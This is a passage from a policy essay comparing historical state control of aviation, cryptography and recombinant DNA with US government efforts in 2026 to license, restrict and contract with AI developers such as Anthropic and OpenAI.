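By March 9 ten people had died. Roosevelt reprimanded Foulois, who suspended flights for more than a week, removed the least experienced pilots and cut the network from 17 routes to eight. Two more fatal accidents followed in March, and then the service settled down. The Post Office reopened the contracts to bidding in April and awarded temporary ones on May 3. Airlines that had lost their contracts could not bid, but most got around the rule by changing their names slightly. The Army flew its last mail on June 1.

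Twelve people died in the Army's 1934 airmail operation. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 66 crashes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *June 1, 1934* gives an official total of 57 and a cost of $2.7 million. The Army flew about 1.5 million miles, so it spent roughly $1.80 a mile, compared with the 54 cents a mile the government had paid the airlines in 1933.

The magazine plays down the deaths by pointing out that the Air Corps lost 54 people in flying accidents in all of 1934, compared with 46 in 1933 and 47 in 1935. But carrying the mail was several times as dangerous as the Army's ordinary flying. The mail service had about seven fatal crashes in about 13,000 hours of flying, not counting those on two training flights and a ferry flight. That is more than 0.5 fatal crashes per 1,000 hours. The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) gives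 a rate of 0.09 for the whole Air Corps that fiscal year.

The severe weather, including two blizzards in the first days, can't be the main explanation, because the airlines flew passengers through the same winter. They had fatal crashes too, including one near Salt Lake City that killed eight people. But over the whole year they flew 5.1 million miles per fatal accident, while the Army flew only about 200,000 miles for each of those seven crashes.

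Equipment and training explain more. The airlines had modern planes with radios and the latest instruments, while the Army mostly used open-cockpit biplanes. Army mechanics with no experience of instruments sometimes mounted compasses where the pilot could not see them. Most of the mail flew at night, but only 31 of the 250 pilots had more than 50 hours of night flying. Many pilots distrusted the new instruments and tried to fly beneath the clouds instead. The airlines also blamed poor training and a lack of radios at the time, according to a press report in Papers Past. They had an interest in saying so, but Foulois later admitted much the same.

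The episode does not show that state operation fails in general, though it is often cited that way. Post Office pilots were also government employees, and they had become fairly safe once they had experience and lighted routes. The Army's record also improved after the March pause, although better weather and fewer routes must have helped. When the government took over the railroads in 1917, it kept the people who ran them, but in 1934 it replaced experienced airline crews with Army lieutenants at ten days' notice. A government that took over a technical industry would need to keep its specialists or allow much more time to train new ones.

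The reason for the takeover also later looked weaker. In 1941 the Court of Claims found no fraud in the 1930 contracts, and the next year the government agreed to pay the airlines for their lost revenue.

### The crash that killed Senator Cutting

On May 6, 1935, a TWA airliner bound for Kansas City could not land there because of fog and continued toward an emergency field at Kirksville, Missouri. About 16 miles short of the field, with 27 minutes of fuel left, the pilot came down through the fog and flew low over rolling country. A wingtip struck the ground as he turned. Five people died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico.

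The Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, investigated the accident. Two officials heard 59 witnesses in Macon and Kansas City, according to the bureau's *Statement of probable cause concerning an Aircraft Accident* (1935). They blamed the weather and inaccurate forecasts by government and company meteorologists. They also found that TWA had committed five "inexcusable violations" of the rules, for which the company faced a fine of up to $2,500. TIME called this the first such fine in American airline history. If so, the regulator had gone more than eight years without fining an airline for breaking the safety rules.

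The Bureau also operated the airway's navigation aids, so it was investigating an accident that its own equipment might have helped cause. In June 1936 a Senate committee under Royal Copeland blamed the crash on faulty navigation aids, as aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History* recounts. Witnesses had spent five days condemning the Bureau almost unanimously, and the committee's investigator said the Bureau had "economized to a hazardous extent", according to TIME's *Transport*. The number of airway beacons had fallen by nearly a quarter between 1932 and 1934, though the Bureau had restored most of them by the end of 1935.

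It is hard to say which report was right about the crash. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned XXVIII* praises the Bureau's investigation for keeping to the facts, and the senators were investigating a colleague's death. TWA could have broken the rules and still received bad signals from the ground. But even a correct report from the Bureau would have been hard to trust on this question because its roles conflicted, as the Atomic Energy Commission's later did.

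### What Congress changed in 1938

The government had meanwhile completely taken over one safety task from the airlines. As the risk of collisions grew, a group of airlines set up the first three air traffic control centers in 1935, with the Bureau's encouragement. The Bureau took them over the next year, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. This is a small exception to the pattern in which danger in peacetime led only to licensing. The airlines kept their planes, and they had good reason to prefer a neutral controller to one who worked for a competitor. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes how some British and American internationalists between the wars wanted to go much further and put aviation under international control, but failed.

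The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) kept the certificates for pilots and aircraft and moved regulation to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority outside the Commerce Department. Its five members wrote the safety and economic rules, a separate administrator ran the airways, and a three-member Air Safety Board investigated accidents. This separation gave investigators much more freedom to attribute accidents to the government's own beacons.

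The arrangement lasted only two years. In 1940 Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. But he left the airways with a different agency, so the investigators still did not work for the people who ran the beacons.

The Act also gave the federal government control of fares and routes. The airlines had started the push for a new law, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. Since 1934 they had dealt with three federal agencies with overlapping responsibilities, and they had to compete harder for mail contracts. Under the new law an airline needed a certificate for each route, and companies already flying the mail could get permanent ones. Over the next 40 years the government admitted no new major airlines to long-distance routes. Critics of radio licensing describe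 a similar bargain between officials and established companies.

| | Powers the state gained or used | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Air Mail Act, 1925 | Choosing and paying mail contractors | Flying the mail, which had been a government job |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Licensing pilots and aircraft, traffic rules, airways, accident investigation | Airlines, aircraft makers, most airports, routes and fares |
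| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | The same safety powers, plus control of routes and fares | Ownership and daily operation of airlines |

### How much regulation explains the fall in accidents

The figures below are from the Aircraft Industries Association, which took them from government statistics. Private flying here means all civilian flying except scheduled airlines.

| Year | Airline miles per fatal accident (millions) | Airline deaths per million miles | Private flying deaths per million miles |
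|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 4.8 |
| 1928 | 0.9 | 2.21 | 6.0 |
| 1930 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 4.6 |
| 1932 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 4.1 |
| 1934 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| 1936 | 8.0 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 1938 | 13.9 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 1939 | 41.3 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 1940 | 36.3 | 0.41 | 1.2 |

Fatal airline accidents became much rarer after 1928, but deaths fell less steeply because planes were carrying more people. Eleven accidents killed 23 people in 1928, and eight killed 61 in 1936. Passengers' risk improved even less evenly. There were 22 million passenger-miles per passenger death in both 1933 and 1938, with worse years in between, according to TIME's *Science* (1940).

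The figures begin in 1927, so they include no unregulated airlines for comparison. The best substitute is the Army, which the Air Commerce Act did not cover. Its rate of fatal accidents per flying hour fell by about 70% between 1921 and 1926, before the Act could have had any effect, and by roughly half between 1928 and 1938. Better aircraft and training were evidently making flying safer without the Commerce Department's help.

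Private fliers also needed federal licenses, but between 1928 and 1938 the distance they flew per fatal accident rose less than threefold, while the airlines' rose about fifteenfold. Basic licensing therefore can't explain most of the airlines' safety gains. Airlines bought larger planes with several engines and hired full-time professional pilots, and they had more to lose from a crash.

The airlines also benefited most from the federal airways, which grew from about 2,000 miles in 1926 to nearly 24,000 in 1938. The number of radio-range stations, whose signals guided pilots in poor visibility, rose from nine in 1929 to 215 in 1938. Regulation, broadly defined to include the airways and the special standards for airlines, probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, though nobody can separate that share precisely from the effect of better aircraft.

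The airlines' excellent safety record in 1939 is weak evidence that the 1938 Act made flying safer. They had only two fatal accidents that year, so one or two more would have changed the fatal accident rate a great deal, and 45 people died in 1940.

Aviation is still strong evidence that a very dangerous industry can become much safer without state ownership. But it became safer partly because people learned from crashes, including those that killed Rockne and Cutting. Learning about nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics in the same way would be far too deadly.

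### Safety rules and economic control

The government could license pilots and inspect planes without controlling fares or routes. The average fare had already fallen from 12 cents per passenger-mile in 1926 to 5.7 cents in 1938 before the government controlled fares, although prices in general also fell during the Depression. Supporters of control could argue that airlines with secure profits would spend more on safety.

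Congress ended economic control in 1978 but kept the safety rules, so we can check that argument. Fatal accidents averaged about 1.1 per million departures in the ten years before 1978 and about 0.5 in the ten years after, according to figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003). Aircraft were still improving, so deregulation probably didn't cause the decline. But ending economic control clearly did not bring back the old danger.

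## Technologies that states failed to take over or left alone

Advocates of state leadership of AI mostly cite technologies that governments did control. They seldom cite American airlines, because those stayed in private hands. Governments also tried and failed to control some technologies that officials considered dangerous, and never tried to take over others.

### Selection on the outcome

A list of takeovers can't show how often danger leads to a takeover, because it leaves out the dangerous technologies that states didn't take over. Five takeovers would be nearly all the possible cases if only six dangerous technologies had ever existed, but a small share if there had been a hundred. Picking only cases that had the outcome being explained is a mistake social scientists call selection on the outcome.

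The remedy is to also count the technologies that states failed to take over or left alone. The table sorts the historical cases by whether officials or legislators thought private control was dangerous and whether the government then took ownership or control.

| | Government took over | Owners kept control |
|---|---|---|
| **Private control judged dangerous** | Wireless (1917), Canadian uranium (1944) | Arms makers, aviation, broadcasting, nuclear power plants after 1954, cryptography, recombinant DNA |
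| **Not judged dangerous, or danger wasn't the reason** | Railroads, telephones, Smith & Wesson, German rocketry | Nearly everything else, from typewriters to refrigerators |

Some of these placements are debatable. Canada wanted a secure supply of uranium at least as much as it feared private owners, and interference between broadcasters was only a mild danger. Atomic bombs are missing because no private owner ever had one.

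Governments took over two of the eight dangerous technologies in the top row, and four of the many thousands of other technologies in the bottom row. Danger therefore seems to make a takeover more likely, but it usually leads to something milder than a takeover. The true share of dangerous technologies taken over is probably below a quarter, because famous takeovers are easier to remember than dangerous technologies that stayed private, such as dynamite, cars and pesticides.

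Advocates of state leadership could reply that only threats to national security should count. That would remove cars and pesticides from the top row, but not cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, which American officials considered vital to national security and tried to control for more than 20 years.

### The National Security Agency and the professors

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Until the 1970s it dominated American work on cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

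In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography. With older codes, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In the new system, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it, so strangers can communicate securely. Three researchers at MIT soon found a practical way to do this, now called RSA after their initials.

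The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break. It also had old equipment to protect. Wallerstein notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that some American encoding machines dated from soon after the Second World War and that published research could shorten their useful lives.

The NSA first approached the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic research. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) recounts that in 1977 NSA officials told the foundation that federal law gave them exclusive control of cryptography research. They backed down when a foundation official challenged the claim. The foundation agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals but kept the right to fund them even if the NSA objected.

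That summer an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to an engineering society, warning that papers at its next symposium might violate export laws. Leung treats the letter as part of the agency's campaign, though a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers to ensure that their universities would give them legal backing. The government took no action.

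In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. The inventors of a cheap voice scrambler in Seattle received a similar order. The government withdrew both orders within months, after protests in the press. The NSA itself was divided over the scrambler. Two of its directorates opposed classifying it, according to an internal history quoted in Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), and one official wrote that it was "too late to try to close the door".

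The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued in public that cryptography should be secret from the moment of discovery, as nuclear weapons data were. A study group rejected compulsory review and proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. This was a sensible compromise, but it suited an unusually small field. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year.

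### Export controls and the Clipper chip

The government limited the use of encryption much more successfully than it limited research. The law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed an individual license to export them and had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call these controls "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, even inside the United States.

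The export controls also weakened the encryption sold within the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore sold only the weak version. In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports quickly if the encryption key was no longer than 40 bits (40 ones and zeros). Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

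In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones much stronger encryption. Federal agencies, however, would hold a copy of every chip's key and release it to police who had a court order. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a phone whose calls the American government could decrypt. Leung reports that all but two of the 320 public comments were negative.

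The US government adopted the Clipper chip as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Researchers at AT&T found that users could easily bypass the feature that gave police access to encrypted communications. The Justice Department had agreed to buy 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market, but other buyers took fewer than 8,000. A second plan, under which private companies would hold the keys, did little better.

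Officials then relaxed the export controls in stages. In 1996 they moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's civilian controls, and in January 2000 they let companies export retail encryption products much more freely.

### Why the controls failed

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and it quickly spread abroad because code is easy to copy. Customs officials opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program as a book in a typeface that computers could scan, and the government didn't object. The export rules had become hard to defend. The engineer Phil Karn could not get permission to export a disk of encryption code, although anyone overseas could buy a book containing the same code.

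The courts gave researchers only limited help. In 1996 one federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the export rules violated the First Amendment rights of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program. Another judge dismissed Philip Karn's challenge to the same rules that year. An appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the government relaxed the rules before any higher court settled the question.

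Commercial pressure probably mattered most. Banks and online shops needed encryption, and foreign companies were willing to supply it. In the mid-1990s an industry association counted 210 foreign encryption products and 288 American ones, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the Clipper policy and its successors, and concluded that the industry's warnings about lost growth were decisive. The group was small, and some members had reputations to protect, but the conclusion fits the product counts.

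By the end of the 1990s, policymakers had accepted that strong encryption was good for the economy and for security, according to New America's *With Encryption Once Again Under Threat*. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had nevertheless continued in secret to work against it, by trying to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems. Strong encryption is now routine despite these efforts.

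Export controls gave the NSA perhaps two decades in which most people used weak encryption or none, but they also left Americans' own data poorly protected. The case is strong evidence against relying on state leadership for containment, because the government started with a near-monopoly and the best experts and still lost control of the knowledge within a few years.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists restricted their own research on recombinant DNA before the government did. They learned to make it in the early 1970s by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

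In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the risk. Riskier work would need specially built laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

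The NIH could cut off funding to a university that broke its guidelines, but it had no such power over a company that took no federal money. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, made the guidelines binding on companies within its limits.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows the difference. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for its work with human DNA. Genentech, a young California company, made the insulin first that summer, using genes that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines hardly restricted. Nobody was hurt, and Genentech said it followed the guidelines, but following them was voluntary.

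The harms that biologists feared in 1974 have not appeared. In 1979 NIH scientists reported putting DNA from a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. The NIH began to relax the guidelines that year. Strict containment might explain the absence of harm up to then, but not during the decades of routine work that followed under much looser rules.

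Some researchers deliberately alter dangerous germs. In 2011, for example, two teams produced versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Leung describes how the government has gradually tightened control over such research since 2001, including by restricting funds for experiments that make germs more dangerous.

The guidelines are therefore weak evidence for regulation. They let useful research continue, but the original danger was mostly imaginary, so they can't show that similar rules would prevent a real disaster. The pause is also hard to copy because it took place in a small field before anyone was making money from the technique.

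### Jade Leung's model

Jade Leung's doctoral thesis at Oxford avoids part of the selection problem. She chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography because they mattered to both the economy and national security, not because a government had taken them over. Her model, which she based on earlier research and general intuition, describes how states, companies and researchers behave as such a technology matures:

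1. Emergence and promise: The government pays for most of the research, because investors find it too uncertain.
2. Commercialization and proliferation: Companies see profits and become the main funders. The armed forces take an interest, and foreign rivals begin to catch up.
3. Consolidation and contestation: A few companies dominate. Often after an accident or a case of misuse, the state tries to regain influence through laws, export controls and purchases.

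In this model the companies stay private, and the state becomes their customer and regulator. This is closer to soft nationalization than to the single government project that Aschenbrenner expects.

Aerospace departed furthest from the model. The government remained the industry's essential customer, so it kept more power than the model predicted. The starting point also mattered, since cryptography began as a military technology and officials cared about security from the beginning, whereas in biotechnology they first cared about economic growth. The model also predicted that the public would criticize companies for selling to the government, but this happened only in cryptography. Researchers clashed with companies over ethics only in biotechnology.

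Leung says the case studies led her to refine the model, so its fit with them isn't an independent test. Her 2019 predictions for AI are a better test.

She expected the American government to use export controls on AI, with resistance from companies and researchers and limited success in controlling software. Her prediction has held up well. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the government told Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

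That order took effect far faster than any control on encryption, because customers used the models through the company and had no copies. But it couldn't stop foreign developers. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model and planned to let anyone download the weights. In British and American government tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

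Leung also predicted that AI companies would divide over working with the state. Little-known contractors would sell to the armed forces, while a few famous companies might refuse on ethical grounds. Companies have divided, but not by how well known they are. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are among the most famous AI companies. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over limits on how the military could use the models, not over whether the company should sell to it at all.

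Her last prediction was that researchers would lose influence. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Leung thought such victories would become rare. Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons supports her prediction, but the OpenAI crisis of November 2023 doesn't. OpenAI's staff had great power over the company, and their threat to resign helped to bring Altman back as chief executive within days, though they were using that power to restore him rather than to restrain him.

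## How far AI resembles the historical cases

By December 2026 the US government was deciding when some of the most capable AI models could reach the public, although Congress had not passed a law that clearly gave it this power. Private companies still owned the models. The arrangement looks a lot like the radio licensing of the early 1920s. As a technology, AI has more in common with cryptography and aviation than with the atomic bomb, though its dependence on scarce chips makes it partly like the bomb.

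### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to comply. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to get its software anyway.

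Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national defense and the other treats its technology as essential. He also explains that the Act's power depends on what the government demands. The government can clearly put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It might be able to demand Claude without the contract's restrictions, but Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product. Forcing the company to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend in court and might violate the First Amendment.

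Retraining would also be a practical problem. The Smith & Wesson factory could make the same guns under Army management, but a government that wanted to change how a model behaves would need the developers' cooperation or equally skilled people of its own.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth carried out the threat to exclude it by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump also banned it across the government. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

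In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that an overly restricted model would shut down during an operation. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s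 Case Next?*, 2026).

In 1918 the government seized a gun maker's factory after the company defied it. In 2026 the government had other suppliers, because several AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The appeals court's worry is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but not to keep contractors from using Claude for non-military work. That restriction on contractors strengthens the critics' case against state control.

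### Licensing without a licensing law

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asked officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The order also included a clause denying that it authorized mandatory licensing.

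Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, but the government had not published a case for the order that anyone could check. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

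On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the federal government, and quotes OpenAI's objection to making such a process "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

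Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that the steps together did. Conner thinks OpenAI agreed to the request because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is very plausible, though OpenAI also had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

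It is doubtful that such a system is legal. When the June order came out, Just Security argued that the administration could not require permits without a statute authorizing it to, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. Export control law gave officials some authority over foreign users, which in practice was enough to cut off everyone's access to two models.

Herbert Hoover was in a similar position in the early 1920s. He also worked from the Commerce Department, and he rationed radio frequencies with little legal power to refuse anyone. His system lasted while broadcasters cooperated, and collapsed when Zenith defied him and won in court. The present system could fail in the same way if a large developer sued over a refusal. Hoover announced which station had which frequency, but the present system's criteria are secret, which makes favoritism harder to detect. Conner worries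 that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

The administration has also relied on promises. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In December the task force and the companies agreed on a December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

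Aviation's voluntary safety code before 1926 could not stop a careless operator from flying, and the AI accord likewise cannot stop a careless developer. The accord's signatories concede that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government clear legal power to block dangerous models. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

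| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do | Closest historical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Lighter than the aviation law of 1926 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approve or refuse the release of each advanced model | Aircraft certificates and radio licenses |
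| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit how fast capabilities grow | Nuclear plant licensing, with inspectors on site |

MONITOR would mostly put the administration's current practice into law. That would be an improvement if MONITOR also gave companies published criteria and a right to appeal, as the Radio Act of 1927 did.

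The SAFE AI Act goes further because it would also regulate research. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, and the regulator could limit growth in the model's capabilities or in the inputs to its development. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The historical licenses rarely regulated a developer's own work this closely. The nearest precedents are the 1946 limit on the size of private nuclear facilities and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA.

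Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

A separate Ban Superintelligence bill would impose a prohibition, which isn't one of the five forms of control. The 1946 Act banned private companies from making atomic bombs, but the government went on making them. A ban that also applied to the government would have no precedent among these cases.

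The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, which can conflict with regulating it. In the 1920s and 1930s, its aviation branch kept accident findings secret to spare the airlines bad publicity. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A separate AI agency would still answer to the president, but it wouldn't also be responsible for promoting the industry.

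### The features side by side

| | Wireless, 1917 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Aviation, 1926 | Cryptography, 1990s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Companies and inventors | The government, through contractors | Companies; the Post Office built the airways | The NSA, then universities and companies | Companies |
| Who paid | Customers, including the Navy | The government | Investors and mail contracts | Mostly customers | Investors and customers |
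| Scarce input | None | Uranium | None | None | Advanced chips |
| Copying | Fairly easy from ordinary parts | Very hard | Hard without a factory | Trivial | Trivial for anyone who has the weights |
| Civilian use | Ships, overseas messages, hobbyists | Almost none | Mail and a few passengers | Banking, shopping, email | Hundreds of millions of people |
| War or emergency | War | A war had just ended | No | No | No general emergency |

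Private companies built today's leading AI models, much as they had built most commercial radio stations by 1917. The Navy could run those stations because it already had trained operators. The US government has few people who can train a leading model, so after a takeover it would depend on the same researchers as before, and they could resign. In 1934 the government replaced the people who knew how to carry the air mail, and twelve people died. The government's dependence on private researchers favors regulation over state leadership. The case for state leadership would be stronger if the government first built a strong laboratory of its own.

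Financially, AI most resembles the railroads, which were also huge and privately financed, and which the government ran without buying. The government has less leverage as a customer than it had over aircraft makers between the wars, because AI companies depend much less on its orders. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it kept its restrictions and later sold shares to the public. The government will therefore find it harder to steer AI through purchases alone, which weakens the mildest version of soft nationalization and strengthens the case for a licensing law.

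### Whether chips are the new uranium

If AI has an equivalent of uranium, it is the advanced chips that companies use to train and run models. Chips are in one way easier to control. A rival can mine uranium where it finds deposits, as the Soviet Union did in Saxony, but advanced chips require factories and machines that few companies can build. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, and its factories rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, so a country that loses its supplier falls further behind.

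The more important difference is that the amount of uranium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the amount of computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Bomb designers also learned to get more from their material, but far more slowly. If the sixfold rate continues, a rival that has a tenth as many chips as the leader, but learns of better algorithms equally quickly, could match the leader's present ability once the computing requirement falls tenfold. That would take log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months. The leader would have advanced by then, but if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the chip shortage would only have postponed it. A legal threshold based on computing would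 become outdated at the same rate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and after two years at this rate, that much computing would achieve what had previously taken 36 times as much.

Chips still matter, because a country with more of them can run more experiments and serve more users. If AI systems do much of the research, more chips might even widen a lead. The 15-month figure depends on the better algorithms spreading, so a leader that kept them secret could stay ahead for longer.

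So far, though, the American lead is short. The best models with downloadable weights come from Chinese companies and trail the leading American ones by months, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs. The Chinese companies got this close despite export controls on chips, although Congress suspects that some companies have evaded the controls. In December 2026 members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether a company called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

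Uranium is the right comparison for chips, but the Allied uranium monopoly delayed the Soviet bomb only modestly. A chip monopoly would probably delay a rival's access to any particular AI capability by less, though even that delay could be valuable. The comparison supports a limited role for the state, in which officials license chip exports and track large data centers. They can do both without owning or running an AI company, so the comparison supports state leadership less than its advocates often assume.

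### Copying, and secrets in private hands

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them as easily as the encryption program that Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. Until the weights leave the company, however, AI is unusually easy to control. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June, whereas nobody could have withdrawn Zimmermann's program. A government can license a company that runs its models on its own computers and help it guard the weights, but licensing or nationalizing domestic companies will not recall weights that a foreign company has published.

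Ideas are even harder to contain, as a discovery in cryptography showed. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not name any algorithm.

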